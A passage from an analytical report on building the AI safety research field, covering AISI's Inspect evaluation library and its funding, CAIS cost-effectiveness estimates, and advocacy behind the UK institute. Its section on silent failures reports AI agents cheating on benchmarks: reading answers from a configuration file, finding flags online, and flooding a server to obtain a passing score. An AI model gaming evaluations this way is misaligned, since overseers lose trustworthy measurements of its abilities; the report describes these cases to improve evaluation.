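AISI gave those totals in UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. The Playbook describes the rest of the equipment that a large testing programme needs, with links to code where AISI has published it. It has five layers:

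- Evaluate covers writing and running tests, which is Inspect's job.
- Isolate covers sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier work.
- Connect covers the link between researchers and the companies' models, so that an organisation can audit its use and control its spending.
- Run covers the machines, data and computing that researchers work with.
- Scale covers hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

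AISI says serious testing teams usually build much of this from scratch because hardly anyone documents it. A researcher can adopt one layer, and an organisation can use all five as a plan for "building their own AISI". The announcement lists organisations that use Inspect but none that have built anything from the Playbook, so the Playbook's effect is still unknown.

### Silent failures and broken dependencies

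In September 2025, Arcadia Impact, which maintained Inspect Evals, asked users what was wrong with it. Six AISI staff and two CAISI staff sent detailed answers. The complaints fell into several groups:

- Some evaluations crashed because of programming errors.
- Others failed silently. A tool was badly configured or an agent cheated, but the evaluation still finished and reported a score.
- Some of the original benchmarks contained faulty questions.
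- Updates to outside software broke evaluations. When a Hugging Face package moved to version 4.0.0, some stopped working entirely. An update can also change how an evaluation behaves without anyone noticing.
- Users often had to edit the source code to change a scorer or a sandbox.
- Large evaluations were hard to run in hundreds of copies at once.

Users did not fully trust the library, so they checked its evaluations themselves, which brought back some of the duplicated work the library was supposed to remove.

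Silent failures are the most dangerous because, unlike with a crash, the researcher may not notice that something is wrong. CAISI found several in its own tests in 2025. Agents found one of Cybench's answers in a configuration file that CAISI had not meant them to read. CAISI did not say whether the leak came from the public library or its own changes. In four other Cybench cases, OpenAI's GPT-5 or o3 found the flag or a published solution on the internet. On a different benchmark, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular software flaw to make a server stop responding. It sent the server endless random data instead, and the scorer accepted this.

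The problem has continued with newer models. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat.

A shared format can spread such faults, but it can also help evaluators find them. CAISI found its cases with a program built on Inspect that uses language models to read the logs and flag suspicious behaviour for people to check. Maintainers can also refuse to publish weak tests. The public version of Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4* leaves out two groups of tasks because one only simulated the results of the agent's commands and the other could not confirm that a software repair worked.

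### Paying for the library

AISI developed Inspect itself but hired Arcadia Impact to manage Inspect Evals from January 2025. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the work from the maintainers' side. AISI paid for development and maintenance, while Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating volunteers. Groups of five to ten volunteer engineers spent five weeks converting benchmarks under a project manager, who reviewed their plans and code.

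The maintainers also had to check each conversion by running leading models and investigating any result that differed from the published one by more than 5%. Such differences were fairly common because papers often left out settings that affect the score, and the original code sometimes had bugs.

To save money, contributors often tested only 10–20% of the questions or spent at most $100. This makes the check unreliable for smaller benchmarks. Suppose a model gets half of a 500-question benchmark right, and someone checks a converted version on 100 random questions. The standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, so even a perfect conversion would differ from the original score by more than five points about a quarter of the time, and a faulty one could pass by luck.

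As the library gained users and contributors, the maintainers had more bugs to fix and more code to review. Users had complained about slow replies, so Arcadia aimed to respond to bug reports and proposed code changes within three days, and to follow-up messages about those changes within 24 hours. It estimated that meeting these targets at least 80% of the time required 68 hours of engineering (apparently per week), not counting urgent requests or further growth.

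For September to November 2025, Arcadia asked AISI to fund the equivalent of 3.0 full-time staff, up from 1.5. AISI's budget was tight, and a new rule required the contract to include 20% value-added tax. Arcadia instead got £53,000, enough for 1.2 staff, and expected to have fewer than 45 hours of engineering time. It asked donors on Manifund for $50,000 to cover the gap. It warned that without the money it would have to cut either its engineers, which would halt most reviews and bug fixes, or the managers who dealt with users and funders.

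Manifund's regrantors, who give away its small budgets, helped fund the full amount. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000 and thought the library was valuable enough for a large funder to give it hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Apollo relies on Inspect, so he had an interest in its future, but he was also well placed to judge its value. Neel Nanda, who had also paid for some of TransformerLens's upkeep, gave the last $20,000 and agreed that a larger funder should take over.

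The sums were small. The $50,000 brought the three-month budget to £90,000, enough for about three full-time staff. At that rate, the library would cost £360,000 a year, or a little under $500,000. Open Philanthropy's $2.9 million grant for Stanford's cybersecurity benchmark would have paid for about six years of it.

Funders can point to a new benchmark as the result of a grant, but successful maintenance mostly prevents problems they never see. Users also benefit from a free library whether or not they help pay for it. Of the users named in Arcadia's proposal, only AISI appears to have had a contract to pay for it.

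Inspect's development has also relied partly on insecure funding. Anthony Duong, an independent programmer, received two $10,000 grants from Hobbhahn. He had planned to work on Inspect for two months but stayed for seven, five of them unpaid. The project accepted 56 of his changes across Inspect and related software, and Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, based two packages on his code. Duong wanted to continue but was still looking for long-term funding.

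After the appeal, Jay Bailey, the library's technical lead, mentioned a restructuring whose outcome was uncertain. Generality Labs, another London nonprofit, was maintaining the library by 23 November 2026, when version 0.30.0 came out. UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* (2026) names no current funder, so it is unclear whether anyone has provided the long-term support that Hobbhahn and Nanda wanted.

The library also now accepts code only from people the maintainers have approved in advance, although anyone can report a fault and upload a log that demonstrates it. People with a new evaluation can keep it elsewhere and add a link to the library's Register. This should save the maintainers a lot of reviewing, but it seems to leave authors to maintain their own outside evaluations, which they often have little reason to do once they have published a paper.

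It may also make the field harder for newcomers to enter. Matt Fisher, a software engineer with 20 years' experience, joined Arcadia's engineering programme as a volunteer in July 2024 and became the library's main senior engineer six months later. In Arcadia's appeal, three outside contributors praised the maintainers' reviews, and two said they had learned from the work.

Safety Gym lasted because another group rebuilt it, and Inspect Evals got through 2025 with help from a few donors. A team with three engineers and a one-year grant can't count on either, so it would be wise to set aside money for maintenance or find an organisation willing to take over the tool before the grant ends.

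### The same questions at lower cost

Inspect has probably done more to increase the volume of evaluation work than to change its direction. Apollo and METR were already testing AI agents, and they replaced their own software with Inspect to make that work easier. In Arcadia's appeal, AISI researcher Sid Black said the library let his team test models on a much wider range of evaluations and make stronger claims. Ole Jorgensen, also at AISI, described using it to test ideas about new models quickly. Arcadia had asked for supportive statements, so the appeal leaves out disappointed users, but even these supporters did not say that Inspect had led them to a new subject.

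It can also make results more comparable. Inspect's logs show how each model did on each question, and Abbas and colleagues explain how to use this. Suppose model A gets 70 of 100 questions right and model B gets 62. If a researcher has only the totals, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} \approx 6.7 \text{ points}$$

The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so A could be anywhere from 5 points worse to 21 points better. Now suppose the logs show that only A was right on 12 questions and only B was right on four. On the other 84, they did equally well. The researcher can give each question a difference of 1, −1 or 0 and calculate the standard deviation of these differences, which is about 0.39. With N questions, the standard error becomes

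$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{SD_d}{\sqrt{N}} \approx \frac{0.39}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.039, \text{ or } 3.9 \text{ points}$$

The interval now runs from 0.3 to 15.7 points, which is reasonable evidence that A is better. The comparison requires both models to answer the same questions under the same scoring rules, which a shared framework makes much easier to arrange. Small differences between versions can still cause confusion. For example, the library has only 39 of the 40 Cybench tasks that Zhang and colleagues released, because the licence on the other was unsuitable.

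The choice of evaluations also favours established questions. In 2025, the maintainers preferred benchmarks cited in research from major companies or academic groups, though they also tried to fill gaps in coverage. A benchmark for a neglected problem is unlikely to have many citations at first. Most of the library's nine categories mainly covered capabilities, such as coding, mathematics and reasoning. "Safeguards" was the only category named for protection against misuse or other harm. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation tools can also help people develop harmful capabilities.

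The framework is more flexible than the library's contents. Inspect has components for tests with several agents, so a team that wants to study how groups of agents go wrong could use its sandboxes, logs and connections to models, then spend most of its year on that neglected problem. Inspect probably makes both new and old questions easier to study, but no one seems to have counted the researchers who changed subject because of it.

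One contributor, Duong, did switch from maintaining software for studying sparse autoencoders to working on evaluations, partly to find out whether the work suited him. But he was building tools rather than choosing research questions, and Hobbhahn's grants paid for the switch.

### A government as sponsor

Because a government institute doesn't sell the models it tests, it can give shared software credibility that an AI company would struggle to provide. Allaire (2024), in *Case study*, also argued that open code builds trust, since outsiders can check the methods and help improve them. Similarly, Anthropic handed development of Petri, its tool for testing models for deception and other bad behaviour, to Meridian Labs in 2026 so that people would see the results as neutral.

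AISI was also Inspect's first large user. Its researchers needed the software to test leading models, so they could tell their colleagues developing it what didn't work. Apollo expected useful improvements partly because its needs overlapped with AISI's. METR had also made Vivaria open source, so a free framework might have become the standard without AISI. But AISI's engineers and heavy use of Inspect probably helped the field settle on a standard sooner.

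Relying on one sponsor also has risks. AISI's budget and a tax rule left Inspect Evals short of staff just as more people were using it. Apollo switched partly because it trusted Allaire's team to maintain Inspect "for at least a few years", but Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs. AISI and Meridian now develop Inspect together, and AISI lists add-ons by Meridian, the research organisation Transluce and individual programmers. This makes Inspect less dependent on one government's budget. If AISI withdrew, the MIT licence would let others keep developing the code, but they would still need to pay engineers.

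AISI, CAISI and METR can check one another's results, but the checks are less independent when all three use Inspect. A mistake in the software could affect all their tests in the same way and make their agreement look more convincing than it should. Abbas and colleagues warn that a central library could become a single point of failure, or lead evaluators to overlook important capabilities that it doesn't cover. For results that might affect whether a company releases a model, it would be worth having at least one team repeat the test with separate code, even though this brings back some duplicated work.

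## The Center for AI Safety's estimates for competitions, workshops and courses

Nobody seems to have estimated how much new research each pound spent on Inspect produced. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit run by Dan Hendrycks, attempted this kind of estimate for its own programmes. CAIS, which is unrelated to the US government's CAISI, does research, issues public statements about AI risk, and has run competitions, conference events, courses and a free computing service. To help it choose between programmes, it commissioned cost-effectiveness models and published the results in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*.

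### The quality-adjusted research year

The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resistant to inputs designed to fool them. Other work counts for more or less than this. For each participant, the total is

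$$\text{QARYs} = s \, a \int_0^{60} h(t)\, r(t)\, p(t)\, d(t)\, q(t)\; dt$$

Here, s is a weight for the person's job and a is their ability. At t years after the programme starts, h is the time they spend on research, r is the research's relevance, p is their productivity, d is the discount for later work and q is the chance that they are still in AI. A programme's benefit is the difference between the participants' total with the programme and their total without it.

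The Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition at a leading machine learning conference, is the closest thing in the models to a benchmark. A trojan is a behaviour that someone hides in a neural network and that stays dormant until triggered. Entrants competed to detect trojans designed to be hard to find.

1. The budget is $65,000. About $12,000 covers fixed costs such as designing the contest, $50,000 goes on prizes and the rest pays mainly for staff time.
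2. The published totals imply about 200 entrants. Suppose at first that they are all research scientists with 60-year careers ahead, and that the contest gives each a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Each adds 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs, making 120 in total.
3. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one. Many entrants are engineers, so the total falls to 45.
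4. CAIS considers trojan research ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. The model assumes that entrants other than engineers already spend half their time on it and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, an average of 5.05. After the contest, the average rises to 5.15, which corresponds to moving 1% of all their research to trojans. Everyone also works on trojans during the contest. The total rises to 360.
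5. Research a year from now is worth 20% less than research today, and some people leave AI or work below their peak. The total drops to 26.
6. Dividing 26 QARYs by $0.065 million gives 400 per million dollars. The published figure, from unrounded numbers, is 390.

The 1% shift in step 4 is a guess. CAIS asked people who knew the programmes what participants worked on and how the programmes might have changed that, then adjusted the answers for consistency. The analysts admit that this is "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". They recommend comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group, much as Furman and Teodoridis did for the Kinect. An effect this small would be hard to detect, since moving 1% of 200 people's research equals two people changing subject completely.

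QARYs also measure labour rather than discoveries. The organisers reported that entrants greatly improved on strong existing methods of detecting trojans, but the estimate of 26 doesn't count that improvement or any later use of the contest's task by people who didn't enter. The method therefore can't fairly value a library like TransformerLens, which people use without enrolling in anything.

### The ranking and its assumptions

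The table combines the two analyses.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Stipends for undergraduate research | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
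| Funding a talented doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| CAIS's summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The challenge scores far below the workshop and the social event, but slightly above the best student programme. The social event scores highest because of how many professors attended and because it cost only about $15 per participant, compared with $200 for the workshop and $300 for the challenge. It cost so little only because the researchers had already come to the conference for other reasons.

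The benefit is also hard to believe. The budget covers about 350 people at $15 each, so the estimate works out to about 0.43 QARYs per person, equivalent to more than 800 hours of a scientist's work on adversarial robustness. CAIS counted anyone who stayed longer than about five minutes. The analysts don't recommend spending everything on social events, because an event can't absorb much more money.

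Topic matters more than format. The analysts also modelled a hypothetical contest on stopping AI systems from seeking power, which CAIS considers 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. It would cost $50,000 and produce 490 QARYs, 19 times as many as the trojan contest. For someone who thinks trojans are only as important as adversarial robustness, the trojan contest's benefit would be roughly a tenth as large. The analysts say two plausible views about relevance can produce results that differ more than a thousandfold.

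Discounting also makes a large difference. At 20% a year, 60 years of steady research are worth only about four and a half years of research today. The analysts discount later research because research subjects often grow exponentially at first, so early researchers have more influence on where a field goes. Others think the most useful safety work will need future AI models, in which case later research could be worth more. The discount rate hardly affects comparisons between the three conference programmes, which all influence research straight away. Students start later, and research eight years from now is worth only 17% as much as research today, so a lower rate would make most of the student programmes look better against the conference ones.

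The comparison with direct funding also relies on the debatable assumption that the funded scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher. A reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* looked for this multiplier in the published code and found every ability setting equal to one. But the result of 84 QARYs requires the multiplier, since one year × 10 for ability × 10 for relevance is 100 before discounting. Without it, funding the scientist would produce about 17 QARYs per million dollars. The assumption favours direct funding, and the challenge still does better. However, the model counts no benefit from the scientist after the funded year, while it counts small changes in contest entrants for decades.

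CAIS was judging its own work. Its staff helped choose the inputs, and the relevance weights are its own opinions about which research matters. CAIS's summer course still came second to last, though CAIS had already replaced it. The Atlas Fellowship, which came last, has aims besides technical research that the models don't include, and the analysts hadn't discussed its inputs with its main organisers. The analysts describe most of the assumptions as first guesses and the results as a starting point for discussion. The models help identify which disagreements matter, but the evidence behind them is too weak to show that a workshop redirects more research than a contest.

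### SafeBench prizes and free computing

CAIS launched SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks, in March 2024, so the models don't cover it. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded $250,000 in prizes. The AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* reported nearly 100 submissions and eight winners, three of which received $50,000 each. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how useful progress on it would be and how easily people could evaluate the results.

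At least two of the first-prize winners were already well established. One was Cybench, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. The prize added less than 2% to the team's earlier grant from Open Philanthropy. The other was AgentDojo, which tests how well AI agents work and how secure they are under attack. Invariant Labs, which developed it with ETH Zurich, says the team had released it and presented it at NeurIPS before it won. The rules in the Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes* (2024) allowed teams to enter existing papers if they were published after the launch date.

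This doesn't prove that the prizes had no effect, because people may build something in the hope of winning. If five of the 100 or so entries would not otherwise have existed, SafeBench paid $50,000 in prizes for each extra benchmark, much less than Open Philanthropy expected to pay per project in 2023. Nobody seems to have asked the entrants what they would have done without the prizes. Teams also receive a prize only after finishing the work, so prizes suit teams that already have salaries. Three engineers with a one-year grant could enter but could not rely on winning to fund their second year.

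The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also set up a computing cluster, because many researchers outside companies can't afford to run large models. It offered them a support team and free use of 256 A100s, a type of high-end graphics chip. The *CAIS Compute Cluster* documentation lists 80 chips, apparently a later figure. CAIS doesn't seem to have published a budget for the cluster, but renting 80 chips at an assumed $1–2 per chip per hour would cost $0.7–1.4 million a year.

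The cluster's rules direct research more explicitly than most software can. Under the Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form*, users need permission for each new project, and work that improves general capabilities doesn't qualify, even if it also improves safety. CAIS can therefore refuse a project before it starts, whereas anyone can use TransformerLens or Inspect to make AI more capable. CAIS's later safetywashing paper draws a similar distinction between safety and general capabilities.

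CAIS says that the cluster has supported numerous safety projects, and it asks users to acknowledge the help in their papers. Counting those papers would measure how much the cluster was used, but not whether it changed the direction of research. At one point, CAIS limited access mainly to professors because capacity was short, and then closed the cluster to new applicants, according to its *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*. Comparing professors who got access with similar professors who didn't would be a fair test, much like Myers's comparison of grant winners and losers, but no one appears to have done it.

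### What people say drew them in

Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey gives a different view of what builds the field. Asya Bergal, who works on the funder's capacity-building team, reported some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Each of the 329 respondents named the four most important influences on their career, without choosing from a list. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named conferences on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Another 11% named the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk.

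None of the commonly listed influences was a software library, dataset or benchmark. This is evidence against tools as a way to recruit people, but tools may still change what people work on. The survey was about careers, and someone who joined the field because of a university group may have chosen interpretability because the software made it easy to start. The answers also mainly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, before most of the tools in the previous sections existed.

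The funder also found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and respondents may have been more likely to name its grantees because they knew who was asking. The number of mentions depends too on how long a programme has existed and how many people it has reached. MATS, which trains new safety researchers, and the Atlas Fellowship each received six mentions, but MATS was then only about two years old.

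Bergal's interviews show how a programme can affect which problem people work on as well as which career they choose. Marius Hobbhahn used his time at MATS to develop a research agenda. He concluded that AI systems deceiving their developers was the biggest problem and that nobody was building evaluations for it, so he founded Apollo Research. He said Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Bergal selected the interviewees because they were doing work she valued, so the interviews don't show how often this happens.

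### Growth, trainees and mentors

The figure of over a thousand full-time people in 2025 comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff, compared with 300 and 100 in his 2022 estimate. Some of the apparent growth comes from including more organisations. McAleese looked at organisations' websites, LinkedIn pages and publications, then made what he calls an intuitive guess for each. Judging by past revisions, one commenter thought the new count was still 50–100% too low.

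80,000 Hours credits field-building with much of the field's growth since 2017, when it had a few dozen people, but accepts that powerful language models also increased interest in everything to do with AI. A head count can't show how much each contributed, but McAleese's list suggests that new organisations can change a field's direction. AISI, METR and Apollo, three evaluation groups that began in 2023, had about 100 of the 600 technical staff two years later.

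Training has expanded even faster than employment. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) projects that 2,000–2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, at least three times McAleese's count of technical staff. He estimated that technical staff had grown by 21% annually, which would add only about 130 positions in a year. The true number of new positions is probably higher, because his count misses people and funding has risen sharply. Some fellows will return to university, and others may complete more than one programme. Still, these adjustments would have to be very large to close the gap between fellows and new positions.

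Reported placement rates look much better than this comparison suggests. MATS says 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. But MATS is unusually prestigious, and there is little reliable information about other fellowships, many of which accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Programmes this selective may choose people who would have found safety jobs anyway.

Critics disagree about the main obstacle. In an online discussion, tilmanr argued that a shortage of money limits the number of paid positions, so expanding training leaves graduates wondering what to do next. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that a shortage of senior researchers was a major obstacle even where money was available. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations hire people who need little help. AI makes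 this worse for beginners, because experienced engineers are better at spotting bad code from an AI system. Now that Coefficient Giving has much more money to spend, the shortage of senior researchers seems the harder problem.

Bergal nevertheless thinks that many recent recruits at safety organisations would do more good by starting or joining capacity-building projects. Her simplest argument is that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on safety nearly doubles their own impact. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, so she has a stake in this view, but also unusually good access to evidence about what has worked. A commenter replied that perhaps half of those starting now would never catch up with AI systems at research. Another participant answered that many people, including some students, had become useful within a year.

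The extra trainees may increase the amount of safety research more than its variety. Technical employers told MATS Research that they mainly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on established agendas. Most expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work. A tool with good exercises can teach beginners to run experiments without using much of a mentor's time, as TransformerLens does in the ARENA course. It is much less likely to teach them which questions are worth testing, the skill that employers found hardest to develop.

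## Advocacy: the 2023 open letters, the UK institute and later campaigns

AISI, the institute that built Inspect, exists because the British government changed its mind about AI in 2023. Campaigners published two open letters that spring. If the letters changed the government's mind, advocacy helped create both Inspect and a large public programme of safety research.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
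| 13 March | In a review of foreign and defence policy, the UK government announces a taskforce on foundation models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, publishes the "pause letter" |
| 24 April | The government gives the taskforce £100 million |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
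| 30 May | CAIS publishes its statement on extinction risk |
| 7 June | The government announces an international summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | The government names Ian Hogarth as head of the taskforce |
| 1–2 November | The summit meets at Bletchley Park, and the government turns the taskforce into AISI |

The pause letter called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hundreds of prominent people in AI and technology signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). None of the leading companies agreed to the pause. The CAIS statement was a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of all three companies signed it. Neither organisation seems to have published what its letter cost, but the expense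 was probably little more than a website and staff time to collect signatures.

The government announced the taskforce nine days before the pause letter, so the letter can't have caused it. The government announced the £100 million a month after the letter, but its official reasons had little to do with a pause. insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023) gives the aims as safe and reliable use of AI across the economy and a globally competitive UK. According to New Electronics' *UK government announces £100m investment in AI foundation models*, the taskforce was to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services. Pieters (2023) wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, that economic growth appeared to be the main motive.

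When the UK government appointed Hogarth in June, Sunak spoke of a duty to future generations to ensure that AI developed safely. Hogarth had himself advocated a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" in the *Financial Times* in April. Advocacy could therefore have mattered most between late April and June, when the government's programme shifted from using AI to testing it.

### What the participants credit

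Sunak credits the meeting on 24 May with prompting the summit. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Tools and Weapons (*AI's Mythos Moment*), he recalled that the three chief executives told him the technology was improving faster than they had expected and that political leaders needed to prepare for its risks. He thought about this overnight and told his team the next day that they had to bring people together. Some officials were nervous about organising a summit on a new subject in six months.

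TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a different account of the meeting, based partly on information from two people with knowledge of it. In that version, the conversation began with economic opportunities, and Sunak surprised his visitors by raising the risks. He invited them to a summit that the UK was already planning and got them to agree to let the government test their models before release.

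TIME also reports that Sunak asked why the executives had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That sounds like the CAIS statement, published six days after the meeting. Organisers usually collect signatures in private first, so Sunak may have heard about the statement early. But its publication can't have led to the meeting or, if Sunak's memory is right, to his decision to hold a summit. It may have made the summit easier to promote. On 12 June, Sunak told a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about extreme risks.

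Other accounts credit other causes. In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the minister called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Officials also did much of the work. UKTN (2024) describes Nitarshan Rajkumar, a policy adviser, as a leading figure behind the summit and a founding member of the institute. A TIME profile credits the entrepreneur Matt Clifford with helping to design the taskforce.

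The executives' private warning was also advocacy. Both accounts treat the meeting as important, and it is the best-documented influence on the government. Sunak told his version three years later on a podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, and he now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, so he has some reason to portray companies as responsible. Bengio and the other signatories of the pause letter may have made extreme risks a more respectable subject for a prime minister, but none of these participants credits their letter with a decision.

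ChatGPT had made AI a priority for many governments, so the UK would probably have had some kind of AI taskforce even without the warnings. But it might have spent more of the £100 million on public services and less on testing.

### From the institute to research

The UK government founded AISI to test models, and the institute released its testing tool, Inspect, six months later. Its £100 million budget was about ten times that of its American counterpart, according to TIME. By January 2025 the institute had hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch.

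The agreement on early access was vague. The government first tried to use it by asking for the models' weights (their parameters), which are a company's most valuable secret, and the companies refused. Officials then realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface and dropped the request. AISI agreed to use the companies' computers, and in return the companies promised not to keep logs of its tests. Outside researchers could not have obtained this access by building a software library or a benchmark.

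AISI also attracts people who could earn far more elsewhere. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to News Times (2026). But some of the best-known recruits were already safety researchers. Geoffrey Irving, who became AISI's chief scientist, had worked on supervising advanced AI at OpenAI and DeepMind, so hiring him gave an existing line of work more money and staff.

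The Alignment Project, a grant programme that AISI launched in July 2025, was a more deliberate attempt to change the direction of research. It offered grants of up to £1 million and began with £15 million from a coalition that included the Canadian government, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the new backers, and AISI had awarded the first grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

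Irving's team wrote the research agenda partly for people outside AI safety. It describes alignment problems as questions for specialists in complexity theory, game theory, cryptography, cognitive science and other subjects, much like the cancer researchers' lists in Fujimura's account. If Myers's findings apply, this should reduce the funding needed to bring people into alignment, because a complexity theorist can enter the field without giving up complexity theory. Nobody seems to have checked yet how many grant holders were new to alignment, or what the unsuccessful applicants did next.

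AISI's effect on companies is harder to establish than its effect on researchers. The institute has no regulatory power and often keeps its results private. TIME concluded in 2025 that AISI had not yet proved that its testing made AI systems safer. Even so, other governments have taken an interest. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules with some similarities to AISI's approach.

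### Laws that require evaluations

A law can create the steady demand for evaluations that the benchmark developers interviewed by Li and colleagues lacked. The EU's AI Act obliges companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. In July 2025, independent experts working for the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In many cases they must also bring in outside evaluators.

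This law originated before the 2023 letters. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and EU member states added provisions on general-purpose AI to their version in December 2022. Lawmakers negotiated the final rules during and after the campaigns, so the letters may have influenced the details. Some of the same people also helped write the code. Bengio, who had signed both letters, chaired one of the expert groups, and Rajkumar was one of its vice-chairs.

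The code probably increases the volume of evaluation work more than its variety. Companies need tests for the dangers it lists, but regulators can only ask for tests that someone knows how to build. The code itself depended on earlier research, and its drafters had years of work by AISI, METR, Apollo and academic benchmark builders to draw on. There seems to be no estimate of how much research the code has caused.

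Legal demand for safety testing can also disappear. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the US government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, though researchers could still use Inspect and Cybench.

### Why one research institute turned to advocacy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley spent most of its first two decades on research, much of it mathematical, into how to build advanced AI that reliably does what people want. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research. It now sought an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people until scientists understood such systems much better.

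MIRI had lost confidence that research would succeed in time. In 2020 it told supporters that its main newer line of work had made less progress than hoped, and by 2024 it thought the rest of the field was also moving too slowly. It had also come to see governments as more persuadable. The public response to AI in 2023, including the response to co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide shutdown, was more favourable than MIRI had expected.

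Simple arithmetic shows why someone with MIRI's view would not build a research tool. Suppose that making superintelligent AI safe will take 40 years of work at the current pace, and that companies will build superintelligence in five years. A tool that doubles the speed of all safety research would get ten years of work done and leave 30 undone. An agreement that delayed superintelligence by 35 years would leave enough time without any new tools. If the problem needs only eight years of work, the tool would be enough without an agreement.

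The disagreement is therefore partly about how hard the technical problem is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it would take many years of slowdown. He belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China. The disagreement is also about whether governments would make and keep such an agreement, and MIRI's research record does not help answer that question.

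MIRI puts advocacy first, but it still does some research and has had to work on measurement. Its technical governance team studies how countries could verify a halt. In 2025 the team published a draft agreement that would limit the computing used to train models and have inspectors monitor large clusters of chips.

### Politics, voluntary promises and the need for measurements

Advocacy can provoke opposition, which software libraries rarely do. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Open Philanthropy of buying a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI and called the funding "propaganda money". Fortune (2025) reports that he pointed to a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans.

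The poll doesn't support his explanation. Canadians and the Dutch gave answers close to those of Americans in the same international survey, and a campaign aimed mainly at American politics is unlikely to have shifted opinion equally in all three countries. But the accusation shows that a funder's support for campaigns can make its research grants look partisan too. Researchers who take its money may then find it harder to work with a government that distrusts the funder.

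Political support for safety weakened after Bletchley. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that regulation would slow innovation, and neither the US nor the UK signed the declaration. Sunak said on the podcast Tools and Weapons that the new US administration seemed to see concern about safety as being in conflict with growth. The British government dropped "Safety" from AISI's name the same month as the summit, though the institute kept its staff and went on testing models. The weakening of support was part of a general change of government in Washington, so it is hard to blame on the campaigns.

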